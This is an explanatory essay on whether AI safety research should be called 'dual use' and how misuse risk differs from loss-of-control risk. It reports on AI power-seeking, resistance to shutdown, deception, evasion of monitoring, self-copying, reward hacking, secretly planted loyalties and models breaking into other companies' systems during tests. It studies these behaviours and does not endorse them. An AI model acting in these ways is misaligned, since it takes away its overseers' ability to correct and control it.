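# Classifying AI safety research that may raise the risk of losing control of AI

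## How could safety research make AI more dangerous, and why does its name matter?

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause, but some of it may also increase them. For example, a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more closely also makes the system more commercially valuable. Companies then have reason to build stronger systems of the same kind, and people could lose control of one before anyone has learned how to keep such systems under control. Researchers disagree about how often safety work has this effect and what to call the work that does. Many call it "dual use", a term from arms control and biology for things that people can also use to cause harm. Others object that the danger here can arise without anyone intending harm.

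The objection came up in a short exchange on the discussion site LessWrong. Charlie Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, argued that no piece of research is good or bad in itself, because its effect depends on what everybody else does with it. Steiner pictured the future of AI as a strategy game's technology tree, in which each discovery opens the way to others. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more able than people, is at the far end of the tree, in yellow nodes that turn out well and red nodes that turn out badly. Some players do pure research and like to open as many nodes as they can, some want profit, and some will run to the nearest superintelligence whatever its colour. Once anyone opens a red or yellow node, the hastiest researchers start building it, so a player who cares about the outcome must get humanity to a yellow node first.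 Steiner calls research "dual-use" when it is an important step toward nodes of both colours.

One reader replied in the comments that "Dual use is the wrong name for this," and described the dangerous research as any gain-of-function research that makes out-of-control, power-seeking AI more likely. The reader admitted having no better name. In biology, "gain of function" means giving an organism a new or enhanced property, and in the disputed cases it means making a pathogen more dangerous.

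Steiner and the reader agreed more than the reply suggests. In a footnote, Steiner explained that a "bad" AI is bad because of what its motivations lead it to do, regardless of who builds it. The example is an AI that people train by pressing a reward button. While the AI is weak, the button steers it toward the tasks they want, which makes it more valuable. A strong AI with the same motivation makes plans to take control of the button. Nobody in this example intends harm, but "dual use" usually brings to mind someone who does. Steiner also conceded that people conflate several meanings of the term.

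### Capabilities, alignment and RLHF

Capabilities are what an AI system is able to do, regardless of who directs it or why. Alignment is the degree to which the system pursues what its developers or users intend, and alignment research tries to increase it. The two overlap, because a very intelligent system that ignores its owner's wishes is of little use to the owner. Steiner therefore counts alignment as a type of capability.

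Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People judge samples of the model's answers, and the training adjusts the model toward the kind they preferred.

Steiner treats RLHF as the standard example of safety research that other people also want. Paul Christiano worked on it for alignment before profit-seeking researchers did. It then helped OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, make products that sell, which may indirectly bring superintelligent AI closer. The defence of RLHF is that most adopters use it for its original purpose of getting complicated human preferences into a machine. Steiner mostly accepts this defence, but adds that if alignment research raises the economic value of larger models, and of systems that make plans in the real world, it can make bad AI feasible before anybody understands how to build good AI.

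Steiner argued that a few safety researchers could matter, for better or worse, even though by Steiner's estimate roughly 300 people worked on alignment, against 300,000 in AI as a whole. Steiner's example was robustness, the study of how to keep a model working on unusual inputs. Only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022, so one good paper would amount to a fiftieth of the subfield. Most of those papers dealt with present-day applications, and Steiner guessed that the effective number of competitors working on the kind of robustness that matters for superintelligence was nearer ten. These figures are rough, because one year of one conference is not a subfield and the head counts date from 2023. But the argument does not depend much on the exact figures, since people who choose their topics because they expect very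 powerful AI will tend to choose topics that help to build it.

### Why an AI might seek power

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use an AI system, or knowledge about AI, to cause harm. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

The LessWrong reader's phrase "power-seeking" falls under loss of control. It means that an AI system acquires resources, access or influence, or resists correction, because this helps it reach its goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the fullest arguments for expecting this behavior. Power is useful for reaching objectives almost by definition, since an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one. A system that is switched off cannot finish its task, and a system with more money or computing power can usually do the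 task better. So an AI that plans ahead, understands its situation and pursues an objective its designers did not intend will generally have a reason to gain and keep power, whatever that objective is.

Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking from ordinary malfunction with the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one. This behavior is misaligned and could be very harmful, but it doesn't threaten the whole human future. The system would be power-seeking if it also hacked into other computers to calculate its deliveries better, or resisted engineers trying to take it off the grid.

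A rudimentary example of power-seeking comes from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents learned to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to seize the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock them in place, because whichever team controlled these objects tended to win. Carlsmith gives the example limited weight because the environment was simple and nobody had tried to train the behaviour away. Carlsmith also treats the link between unintended goals and power-seeking as an empirical claim, which could be false if training reliably keeps systems from considering plans to gain power.

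Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that the argument moves too fast from what would be useful to what an agent would do. Money would help Thorstad with many aims, and it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught. Thorstad pulls apart three claims:

- Power would help agents reach a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would in fact pursue power.
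- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Fears of catastrophe rest on the last claim, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments support something weaker.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. Most people who would not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company would still cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, people show restraint in good part because power is hard to get, and a very capable AI might get it easily. The disagreement therefore depends on whether training will give AI systems something that restrains them as scruples restrain people. Thorstad is fairly hopeful and reports a small trial in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to imagine itself a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving tumours to everyone alive. This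 answer shows that the model can state the right moral view, but it is much weaker evidence of how a system would act in the middle of a long task with real tools.

Experiments have not settled how plausible loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties that could contribute to it, among them strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. It judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, chiefly that results from artificial tests may not carry over to real use. This rating does not mean that the risk is small. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, which newer models have since far surpassed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes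 the evidence for control-undermining capabilities as growing, but still rates those capabilities as insufficient for an actual loss of control. Classifying research by its effect on this risk therefore requires a forecast, and careful people may disagree about it.

### What a classification is for

A researcher choosing a project needs only a rough classification. Steiner advises people to list the parts of the technology tree they expect to affect and to write stories about how others might use the result. They should sometimes drop work that looks safe and worthwhile when viewed narrowly, but if they dropped everything with a possible bad use, they would accomplish nothing. Another forum post, *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, treats dual use as a matter of proportion and applies this to careers. People who have many ideas and abandon them easily can select the ones with a better ratio, so they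 are better candidates for alignment work inside AI companies than people committed to one big idea.

Researchers can finish a project and then decide not to publish it, but Steiner sees limited use in this. If a result would do harm once other people knew it, researchers should mostly not look for it, and secrets lose their value quickly. The exception is a project that seemed a good idea at the start but turned up something unexpected. Steiner expected disagreement, and noted that organisations such as the AI company Anthropic had kept some research private because they believed it was valuable unpublished.

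Funders and review boards need more precise categories, because a grant application either falls under a restriction or does not. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that United States policy now bars federal money for a defined class of dangerous gain-of-function research. The paper recommends that reviewers of AI-enabled biological work assess the risks before a project begins and again as it proceeds. A ratio may help a researcher compare two ideas, but a funder can't use it to decide whether a restriction applies until somebody sets a cut-off.

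Legal definitions need to be clear enough for outsiders to apply and companies to contest. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control among four systemic risks that model developers must assess. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the Code describes this risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition covers what may happen with a model, so a legislator who wanted to restrict research would also have to specify which experiments make loss of control more likely.

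### How a name steers the people who use it

Suppose a safety team finds a way to keep AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, following instructions throughout a week-long task. A reviewer who thinks of the method as dual use will ask who might abuse it and will think of remedies that place checks on people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), writing about dual-use risks in chemistry and biology, recommends among other measures that developers tie access to verified users and purposes and that suppliers screen orders for materials. Work on alignment can also focus on misuse by people. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, describe alignment methods as dual-use because governments and others could use them for censorship, and they expressly set aside the case of an AI that pursues wrong goals of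 its own.

A reviewer who thinks of the research as "gain of function" will ask what new abilities the experiment gives the model and whether the team can keep the model inside the laboratory. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* applies the term to abilities that no sane person would want an AI to have, such as the ability to tell whether it is operating in the real world. It raises the questions of whether anyone should do such research at all and how anyone could test a proposed alignment method without it.

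Both reviewers could miss the risk that companies will read the paper, sell agents that run unsupervised for weeks, and give them control that people cannot later take back. This could happen even if every user of the new method is honest and nothing escapes from the laboratory.

### What there is to sort, and where safety research ends

A classification may apply to a technique, a paper, a project or a trained model, and the right answer can differ among them. RLHF is a technique, and nobody can recall it now. A paper can be published without some details, and a funder can stop a project halfway. A team that has deliberately trained a model to deceive, to study deception, can lock the model away and publish what it learned. Classifying "the research" as dangerous without specifying which of these is meant leaves it unclear what anybody should do.

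There is also no consensus on which work counts as safety research, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). Some people in the field limit it to work on catastrophic risks from future systems, while others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which looks for hazards in things like aircraft and power plants. The paper favours a broad definition that covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. It treats the choice of definition as practical, because a field's boundaries affect who works with whom, which topics get priority and whose experts policymakers invite.

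Their definition classifies research by its aim, which suits the problem that Steiner and the reader were discussing, because a project can aim at safety and still raise the risk. If people defined safety research by its results, harmful safety research would be impossible by definition, but the experiments would be just as dangerous. However, aim is a poor basis for deciding which research to control. A safety researcher and a product engineer may run the same robustness experiment, one hoping to align a future superintelligence and the other hoping to sell a better chatbot. Only the researcher's experiment counts as safety research, so a scheme that covered only safety research would review it but not the engineer's.

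## How does misuse risk differ from loss-of-control risk?

Misuse starts with a person who wants to cause harm, whereas loss of control can start in a laboratory where everyone has good intentions. The same research can raise both risks in different ways, so a measure that prevents one may not prevent the other.

### How misuse comes about

Misuse requires a person with a harmful aim, access to an AI system or to what people have learned from it, and help that the person would otherwise lack. A model that only gives information already available through a search engine adds little to the danger, even if its answers look alarming.

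*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares this help to rungs on a ladder. The ladder leads to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. Few people or groups start at the bottom. A state has money, laboratories and trained staff, a criminal gang has some of these, and a novice has hardly any. AI adds rungs when it supplies information, writes code or works out why an attempt failed, and the danger depends on how many rungs are still missing. A model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so the explanation is more useful to a state with a civilian nuclear industry than to a novice.

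The guide cites two biology experiments which show that help from AI may not make people more able to cause harm. In one, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage procedure. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what current models would add, but it does show that a test of written instructions is a poor measure of what people can do in a laboratory.

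### How people lose control of an AI system

Loss of control arises through the AI system's own behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, identifies three factors: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

The capabilities that could let an AI escape human control include carrying out long plans alone, deceiving people, recognising a test, evading or disabling monitoring, and copying itself to other computers. Experts don't agree on which combination would be enough.

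A tendency to use these capabilities against human control can come from an instruction, but researchers worry more about misalignment, which can arise even if nobody wants it. The 2026 edition describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In both cases, the AI had learned something close to the intended goal, and the difference showed only in its later behavior.

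The setting matters because it limits what a system can do. The 2026 edition covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and which actions it may take without permission. An AI with access to cloud computing might set up new computing resources or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere, while a customer-service chatbot has no opportunity to do either.

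Misuse risk and loss-of-control risk can arise separately because, as CSIS points out, a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both. For example, a model may obey a malicious user, or it may break a rule while trying to be helpful. The risks overlap when a system is capable of serious harm and uses its skills for ends its operators did not intend, as when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026. In such cases, the model carries out much of the process leading to harm without human help.

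### Active and passive loss of control

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) defined loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control" and people have no clear path to regaining it. Control means the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. The 2026 edition changes the second condition to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". If an AI had copied itself onto computers all over the world, people might be able to remove it only by shutting down most of the internet. That case fits the newer wording better, because people would have a clear path to regaining control but taking it would cause enormous disruption.

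Other definitions differ in emphasis. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared several and found no consensus, partly because some authors write about losing control and others about losing oversight. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus uses almost the same definition as the first Safety Report, and explicitly covers both people who passively give up control and systems that actively undermine it.

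Both editions of the Safety Report distinguish between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, a system undermines human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down, whether or not anyone designed or instructed it to do so. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems and then stop overseeing them, because the decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to follow or because people trust the systems and nothing obliges them to check. Most research concerns active loss of control that nobody intended, and the 2026 edition limits its main discussion to the active kind.

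People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would cause this by itself. For instance, an agent that corrupted a power network's software could leave the operators unable to run the network, even if the agent couldn't run it either.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and on the loosest reading a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails already counts. Uuk and colleagues describe a more useful scale, which Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025. "Deviation" is mild and easy to end, "bounded" loss of control is severe but people can still stop it, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. Classifying research requires choosing a point on such a scale, because a rule against research that might lead to mere deviation would cover much ordinary work on chatbots.

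### How likely experts think it is

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. According to the 2025 edition, some consider active loss of control implausible in the next several years, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so great. The 2026 edition reports the same range of views, from people who regard human extinction as a plausible outcome to people who argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

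The disagreement is partly about speed. The 2025 edition judged that control-undermining capabilities were unlikely to arrive within several years, but that they couldn't be ruled out if progress was extremely rapid. Progress has since been very fast in at least one relevant field. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete alone was doubling every few months. Such evidence weakens the argument that the capabilities will never arrive, but it is less relevant to whether monitoring will work.

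The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues examined eight properties one at a time and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". Three of the researchers scored each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered all of it, and produced results that would carry over to real use. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments that mostly pointed towards the risk. The review also rated agency, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation and learning the wrong goals as weakly plausible. It called autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies of it contradicted each other.

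Only situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". This is the least certain of the ratings, because more generous scoring would reverse it and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* already described leading models as starting to show situational awareness reliably.

Uuk and colleagues suspect that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to show that a result holds in real use, because they can't let a model escape to find out. A regulator who waits for strong proof before restricting an experiment may therefore be waiting for an experiment that nobody should run. The review is also narrower than its title suggests, since it leaves out passive loss of control and does not combine its eight ratings into a probability.

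### Cases on the boundary

Misuse and loss of control overlap when a person orders an AI to escape human control. According to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a single motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might manage this by telling it to resist all interference and ignore later requests. This resembles misuse because it requires a person with access to the system, whose order supplies a tendency to escape control that would otherwise have to come from misalignment. The result is still loss of control, because arresting the person afterwards does not bring the system back under human control.

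The person may not intend harm. Some AI researchers believe humanity should cede control to superior AI systems, and the 2026 edition adds that people attached to an AI might want to remove its restrictions on ethical grounds. Nobody knows how many people would act on such views, and the 2025 edition found little work on safeguards against this.

The risk from a careless developer with good intentions counts as loss-of-control risk. Suppose a company gives a new agent broad permissions on its cloud account because tighter ones would delay the launch. A background check would find nothing wrong with the developer, but the permissions create the setting for a loss of control, which then requires only that the agent have the capabilities and the tendency. The 2026 edition expects companies to face this kind of pressure, because safeguards take time and money and companies believe that adopting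 AI early gives them a lasting advantage.

A system secretly loyal to one person is harder to classify as misuse or loss of control. Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned to a party if it pursues that party's intended objectives. If an engineer secretly trains a company's model to serve the engineer's own ends, the model is aligned to the engineer and misaligned to the company. Under the Safety Report's definition, this is not loss of control, because the engineer still controls the model. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's point of view. By their definition, the company has lost control because it can no longer reliably predict or steer its model.

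If an engineer plants a secret loyalty in a model in order to do harm, misuse is the better label. But screening users would not help, because the harm would come through honest customers' use of the model, and they would not know about the loyalty. The company would have to search for it in the model's behaviour or internal workings, much as researchers search for misaligned goals that nobody planted.

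Convenience, trust and competition can lead people to gradually hand over decisions to AI, even if nobody misuses it and no system resists control. The 2026 edition cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In another study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. These are small effects in narrow tasks, far from the loss of human control over an economy or a government. But they show how people can keep the formal right to overrule a system while losing the habit and then the skill of doing so.

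The three-factor chain does not describe this case well, because the handover can happen without the AI having any tendency to undermine people. Better alignment might speed up the handover, since people delegate more readily to a system that has served them well. If people could still step in but never do, it is debatable whether they have lost control or merely stopped using it.

### Which remedies reduce which risk

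Uuk and colleagues recommend separate frameworks for misuse and loss of control. They argue that the two need different remedies because the danger comes from a person in misuse and from the AI system in loss of control. The table compares five common remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on misuse risk | Effect on loss-of-control risk |
|---|---|---|
| Screening users | Strong where a provider controls access; none once anyone can download the model | Weak; mainly stops people who would free a system on purpose |
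| Secrecy about methods and results | Useful until others steal or rediscover them | Limited; slows the spread of a dangerous method but does not make it safe where it is in use |
| Access limits | Limits on who may use a model keep it from harmful users | Limits on what a model may reach reduce its opportunities |
| Alignment training | Mixed; can teach a model to refuse, or make it a better tool for whoever directs it | The most direct remedy for active loss of control, if it works; little help against gradual handover |
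| Halting development | Withholds new abilities from harmful users but leaves existing models in use | Prevents more capable systems for as long as the halt holds |

Limiting people's access to a model helps prevent misuse, while limiting the model's access to the world helps prevent loss of control. A company that lets only ten vetted employees use a model, but connects the model to the open internet with permission to run any code, has done a good deal to prevent misuse and very little to prevent loss of control.

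Restricting work to trusted people suits misuse because misuse requires someone with a harmful aim. If everyone with access means well and keeps the material secure, no one can misuse it. Loss of control does not require a harmful aim, so the restriction does not prevent it in the same way. Training does not give a model its researcher's good character, and the agent that went to the wrong place for its coin would have done so whoever had trained it.

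Limiting access to trusted people still helps in some ways. When fewer people work with a dangerous system, there are fewer chances for someone to set it up carelessly, provided those few are competent as well as honest. Vetting can also exclude the rare person who would deliberately free an AI. If a safety method makes it easier to build more capable systems, keeping it within a small group may slow competitors who would otherwise use it hastily.

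However, a closed group has fewer outsiders to notice its mistakes. CSIS recommends recurring evaluations by independent testers, and asks developers to disclose enough about their methods for an audit without publishing instructions for misuse. This compromise is easier to reach when the danger lies in specific instructions that developers can leave out. For loss-of-control risk, auditors may need to see the training details that the company wants to keep secret.

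### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In late 2026 two AI companies restricted some of their own research because hostile people might misuse it. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

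The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

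The companies' own restrictions are on record, but the government's request is disputed. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but did not know whether every company had complied. He mentioned a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the agency pushed back on the reports on 8 December.

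The case closely fits the misuse chain. Spies and criminals already want to read other people's messages but lack a method of attack. Secrecy keeps the method from them for a while. Moving to post-quantum encryption protects people even if the method gets out, because the attack then exposes nothing of value. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

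How the work was treated also depended on the particular finding. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The research was much like the work the company later kept secret, but the results differed in what somebody could do with them.

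Some cryptographers object to slowing such work at all. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger, and the joint statement cites Goldwasser for the point that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. This is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses and warn defenders about them, but a weaker reason to publish a working method before people have replaced the encryption it breaks. The companies' policy reflects this difference.

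The same findings have some bearing on loss of control, since the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists offensive cyber capabilities among those that could help an AI system undermine human control. A small, vetted team would do much less to reduce this risk. It could keep the findings from a foreign intelligence service, but the models that helped find the weaknesses are already inside the companies, and vetting staff does not change what those models can do. The new safeguards on internal models are more relevant, although the companies say they are meant to prevent the models from helping to develop attacks.

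## Does "dual use" describe research that advances both alignment and capabilities?

The cryptographic findings of 2026 are dual use in the plainest sense. Defenders can use an attack to learn which encryption to replace, and spies can use the same attack to read other people's messages. Alignment researchers often mean something else when they call their own work dual use, and Steiner's post separates three meanings that people tend to confuse.

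### Three meanings of one term

In ordinary speech, a technology is dual use if it can by itself serve both good and bad purposes. Steiner's example is nuclear technology, which can produce electricity or bombs. Another is AI software for drug discovery, which can look for molecules that heal or molecules that poison. Both purposes are visible in the technology itself, so people can apply the label without forecasting how a research field will develop.

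Many people in AI safety call research "dual use" if it advances both alignment and capabilities. Suppose a team trains a chatbot to check its reasoning before it answers. The chatbot then tells users fewer confident falsehoods, which the team wanted for safety, and it also solves more programming problems. Both gains come from the same honest use, and the team can measure them in a week. Steiner cautions that a higher score on today's tests has no fixed connection to the chance of aligning a superintelligent system.

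Steiner prefers a third meaning, taken from the picture of research as a technology tree. In this sense, work is dual use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. For example, a safe superintelligence would have to keep its goals in situations unlike its training, and a dangerous one would have to keep working in those situations, so both would need robustness. A robustness method might be a step toward both even if it hardly changes today's chatbots. Whether it is depends on what other researchers do later, so the method's classification may change from year to year.

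Alignment research is dual use in the sense that it can advance both alignment and capabilities, but it doesn't follow that society should check who gets it. That rule was made for dual-use technology in a different sense, such as poisons. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) applies the rule to AI models, proposing that a model answer questions in a risky category only if the user's verified credentials match the category. This could separate a chemist from a poisoner, but an engineer at a respectable company who uses a new robustness method to build a stronger agent would pass every check.

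Calling this research "dual use" can give false reassurance by inviting a comparison with nuclear power. Countries accept nuclear power partly because inspectors can look for material diverted from a reactor to a bomb. A company that uses an alignment method to build a more capable agent diverts nothing, so inspectors would have no diversion to look for.

People also confuse a method's effect on current test scores with its long-term effect. A safety method that raises a model's score on a coding benchmark has advanced capabilities today, but it may not have brought dangerous superintelligence closer, because other laboratories might have found the same improvement a month later. It is also a mistake to call a method harmless because it changed no scores, since the builders of a later, more dangerous system may need it.

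### Does the term need a misuser?

The first argument against the label is that "dual use" implies a user who can choose between two purposes. For example, a buyer of industrial lasers can put them in a factory or in a weapon, and export officials try to find out which the buyer intends. The US government's former category for worrying life-science research likewise covered results that could be "directly misapplied" by someone.

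Loss of control doesn't require any such choice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) considers what could happen if AI agents take over AI research and development inside the companies that make them. If those agents are misaligned, they will be in charge of building their own successors. If a company relied on the agents because its safety team had a method for keeping them on task, it would be using that method for its intended purpose, and there would be no second purpose.

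The label also covers two mechanisms that work in opposite ways. An alignment method that succeeds raises misuse risk, because a model that reliably obeys its owner will also obey a malicious one. A method can raise loss-of-control risk if it only partly succeeds and people trust a system that still has unintended goals. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) uses separate terms for such dangers. A "bad principal problem" arises when the person an AI obeys wants to do harm, and a "relative progress problem" arises when alignment work advances capabilities more than it advances safeguards. The paper's recommendations put "dual-use" in quotation marks and associate it with relative progress.

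Other writers use "dual use" to refer to misuse by a bad principal. Ball and Hackemann do so in their warning about censorship, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) asks that alignment papers include a short assessment of dual-use risks, meaning whether a technique helps irresponsible or malicious people misuse AI. A researcher could complete that assessment truthfully without mentioning that a method makes loss of control more likely.

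Defenders of the label can reply that the harmful second use is building an unsafe system. For example, a safety researcher might publish a method for aligning AI, and a company might use it to build a larger model sooner than it otherwise could. The company is then a second user with a different purpose, profit. It doesn't need to be malicious for the label to apply, because arms control doesn't require malice either. Export rules treat night-vision equipment as dual use because both wildlife photographers and armies want it, even though an army may want it for defence.

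Usage also supports the reply. People who study catastrophic risks already apply "dual use" to anything that could do both good and harm, including accidental harm. For example, a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it, on purpose or by mistake.

One could even regard the AI as the second user, though few people who hear "dual use" will think of a machine as the user. The *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* team has argued elsewhere that misaligned agents are a new form of insider risk, which is what security staff call the risk that employees will turn against their employer. Some remedies for insider risk do carry over to AI, such as narrow permissions and close monitoring.

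On balance, the reply works for research that passes from one builder to another. It is much weaker when a team applies its own method to its own systems for the intended purpose. The broad meaning of "dual use" still covers that case, but it also covers almost everything else, and a funder who adopted it would have to apply the label to most of basic physics. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls deep understanding of reality itself dual use, because quantum mechanics helped to produce both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the benefits without the danger. The broad meaning suits Nielsen's argument that the power of superintelligent AI would be dangerous whether people or machines wielded it.

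### The "dual-use foundation model" in US policy

For a little under fifteen months, American policy used "dual use" to cover both misuse and loss of control. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly applicable AI model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or obscuring what is going on.

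The wording doesn't specify who does the evading. A criminal might use a model to hide from the authorities, which would be misuse, or a model might hide its behaviour from its operators, which could lead to loss of control. The order's next sentence suggests misuse, since it concerns safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting a model's unsafe capabilities. However, the order's definition of red-teaming (testing a system for flaws by attacking it) includes "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as misuse, so testers who followed it would have looked for both.

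The order therefore gives limited support to defenders of the label, because it is a legal text in which "dual use" can include an AI that escapes its operators' control. But the order's definition classifies models by what they can do, and a study may contribute to loss of control without producing any model that meets the definition.

Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) called all three dangers on the list "somewhat speculative", though he noted that the best models already showed early signs of the relevant abilities. That judgment soon became outdated, since AI models broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.

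NIST, the US standards institute, turned the definition into guidance but dealt with only one of the two risks. Its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) quotes the whole definition in a footnote but covers only the risk that people deliberately misuse a model. Another footnote excludes accidental harms. One appendix applies the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and another to cyber misuse, but the document has no appendix or other instructions for the third danger in the definition, the evasion of human control. NIST did tell developers to manage other risks too, and pointed them to its general guidance on AI.

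The words "dual-use" added little even in these documents. The draft shortens the term to "foundation models" after its opening lines. NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, repeated the definition in a report on models whose weights anyone can download, and shortened its own version of the term to "open foundation model".

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, days after the draft appeared. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the draft as still in processing after a consultation that closed in March 2025. A new order followed in June 2026. Under this order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies must define "covered frontier model" themselves and judge models by their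 cyber capabilities, in a classified benchmarking process that does not cover evasion of human control.

The Congressional Research Service still uses "dual use" in its own commentary, where it compares advanced AI to the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by an international export-control agreement. Here the phrase has its older meaning of civilian and military use. The commentary also describes an apparent shift in federal attention from AI safety, such as encoding alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

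### Was RLHF dual use?

RLHF is the hardest test of the label "dual use", because its inventors wanted to make AI safer and its best-known result was a product. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained that the simplest plausible strategy for alignment is to have people judge a model's actions by their likely consequences and train the model to take the actions they rate highly. Christiano expected problems with this strategy, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop. But before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in these later problems.

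A working version would let researchers study those later problems. It would also supply parts for more ambitious schemes, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. An early attempt on a language model in 2017 looked unpromising. A larger team at OpenAI finished its first language-model project in 2019, and after a follow-up paper, some of the team began using the method in products.

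RLHF suited products because customers wanted much the same thing as the safety researchers. Nielsen recalls that earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite. An analyst estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

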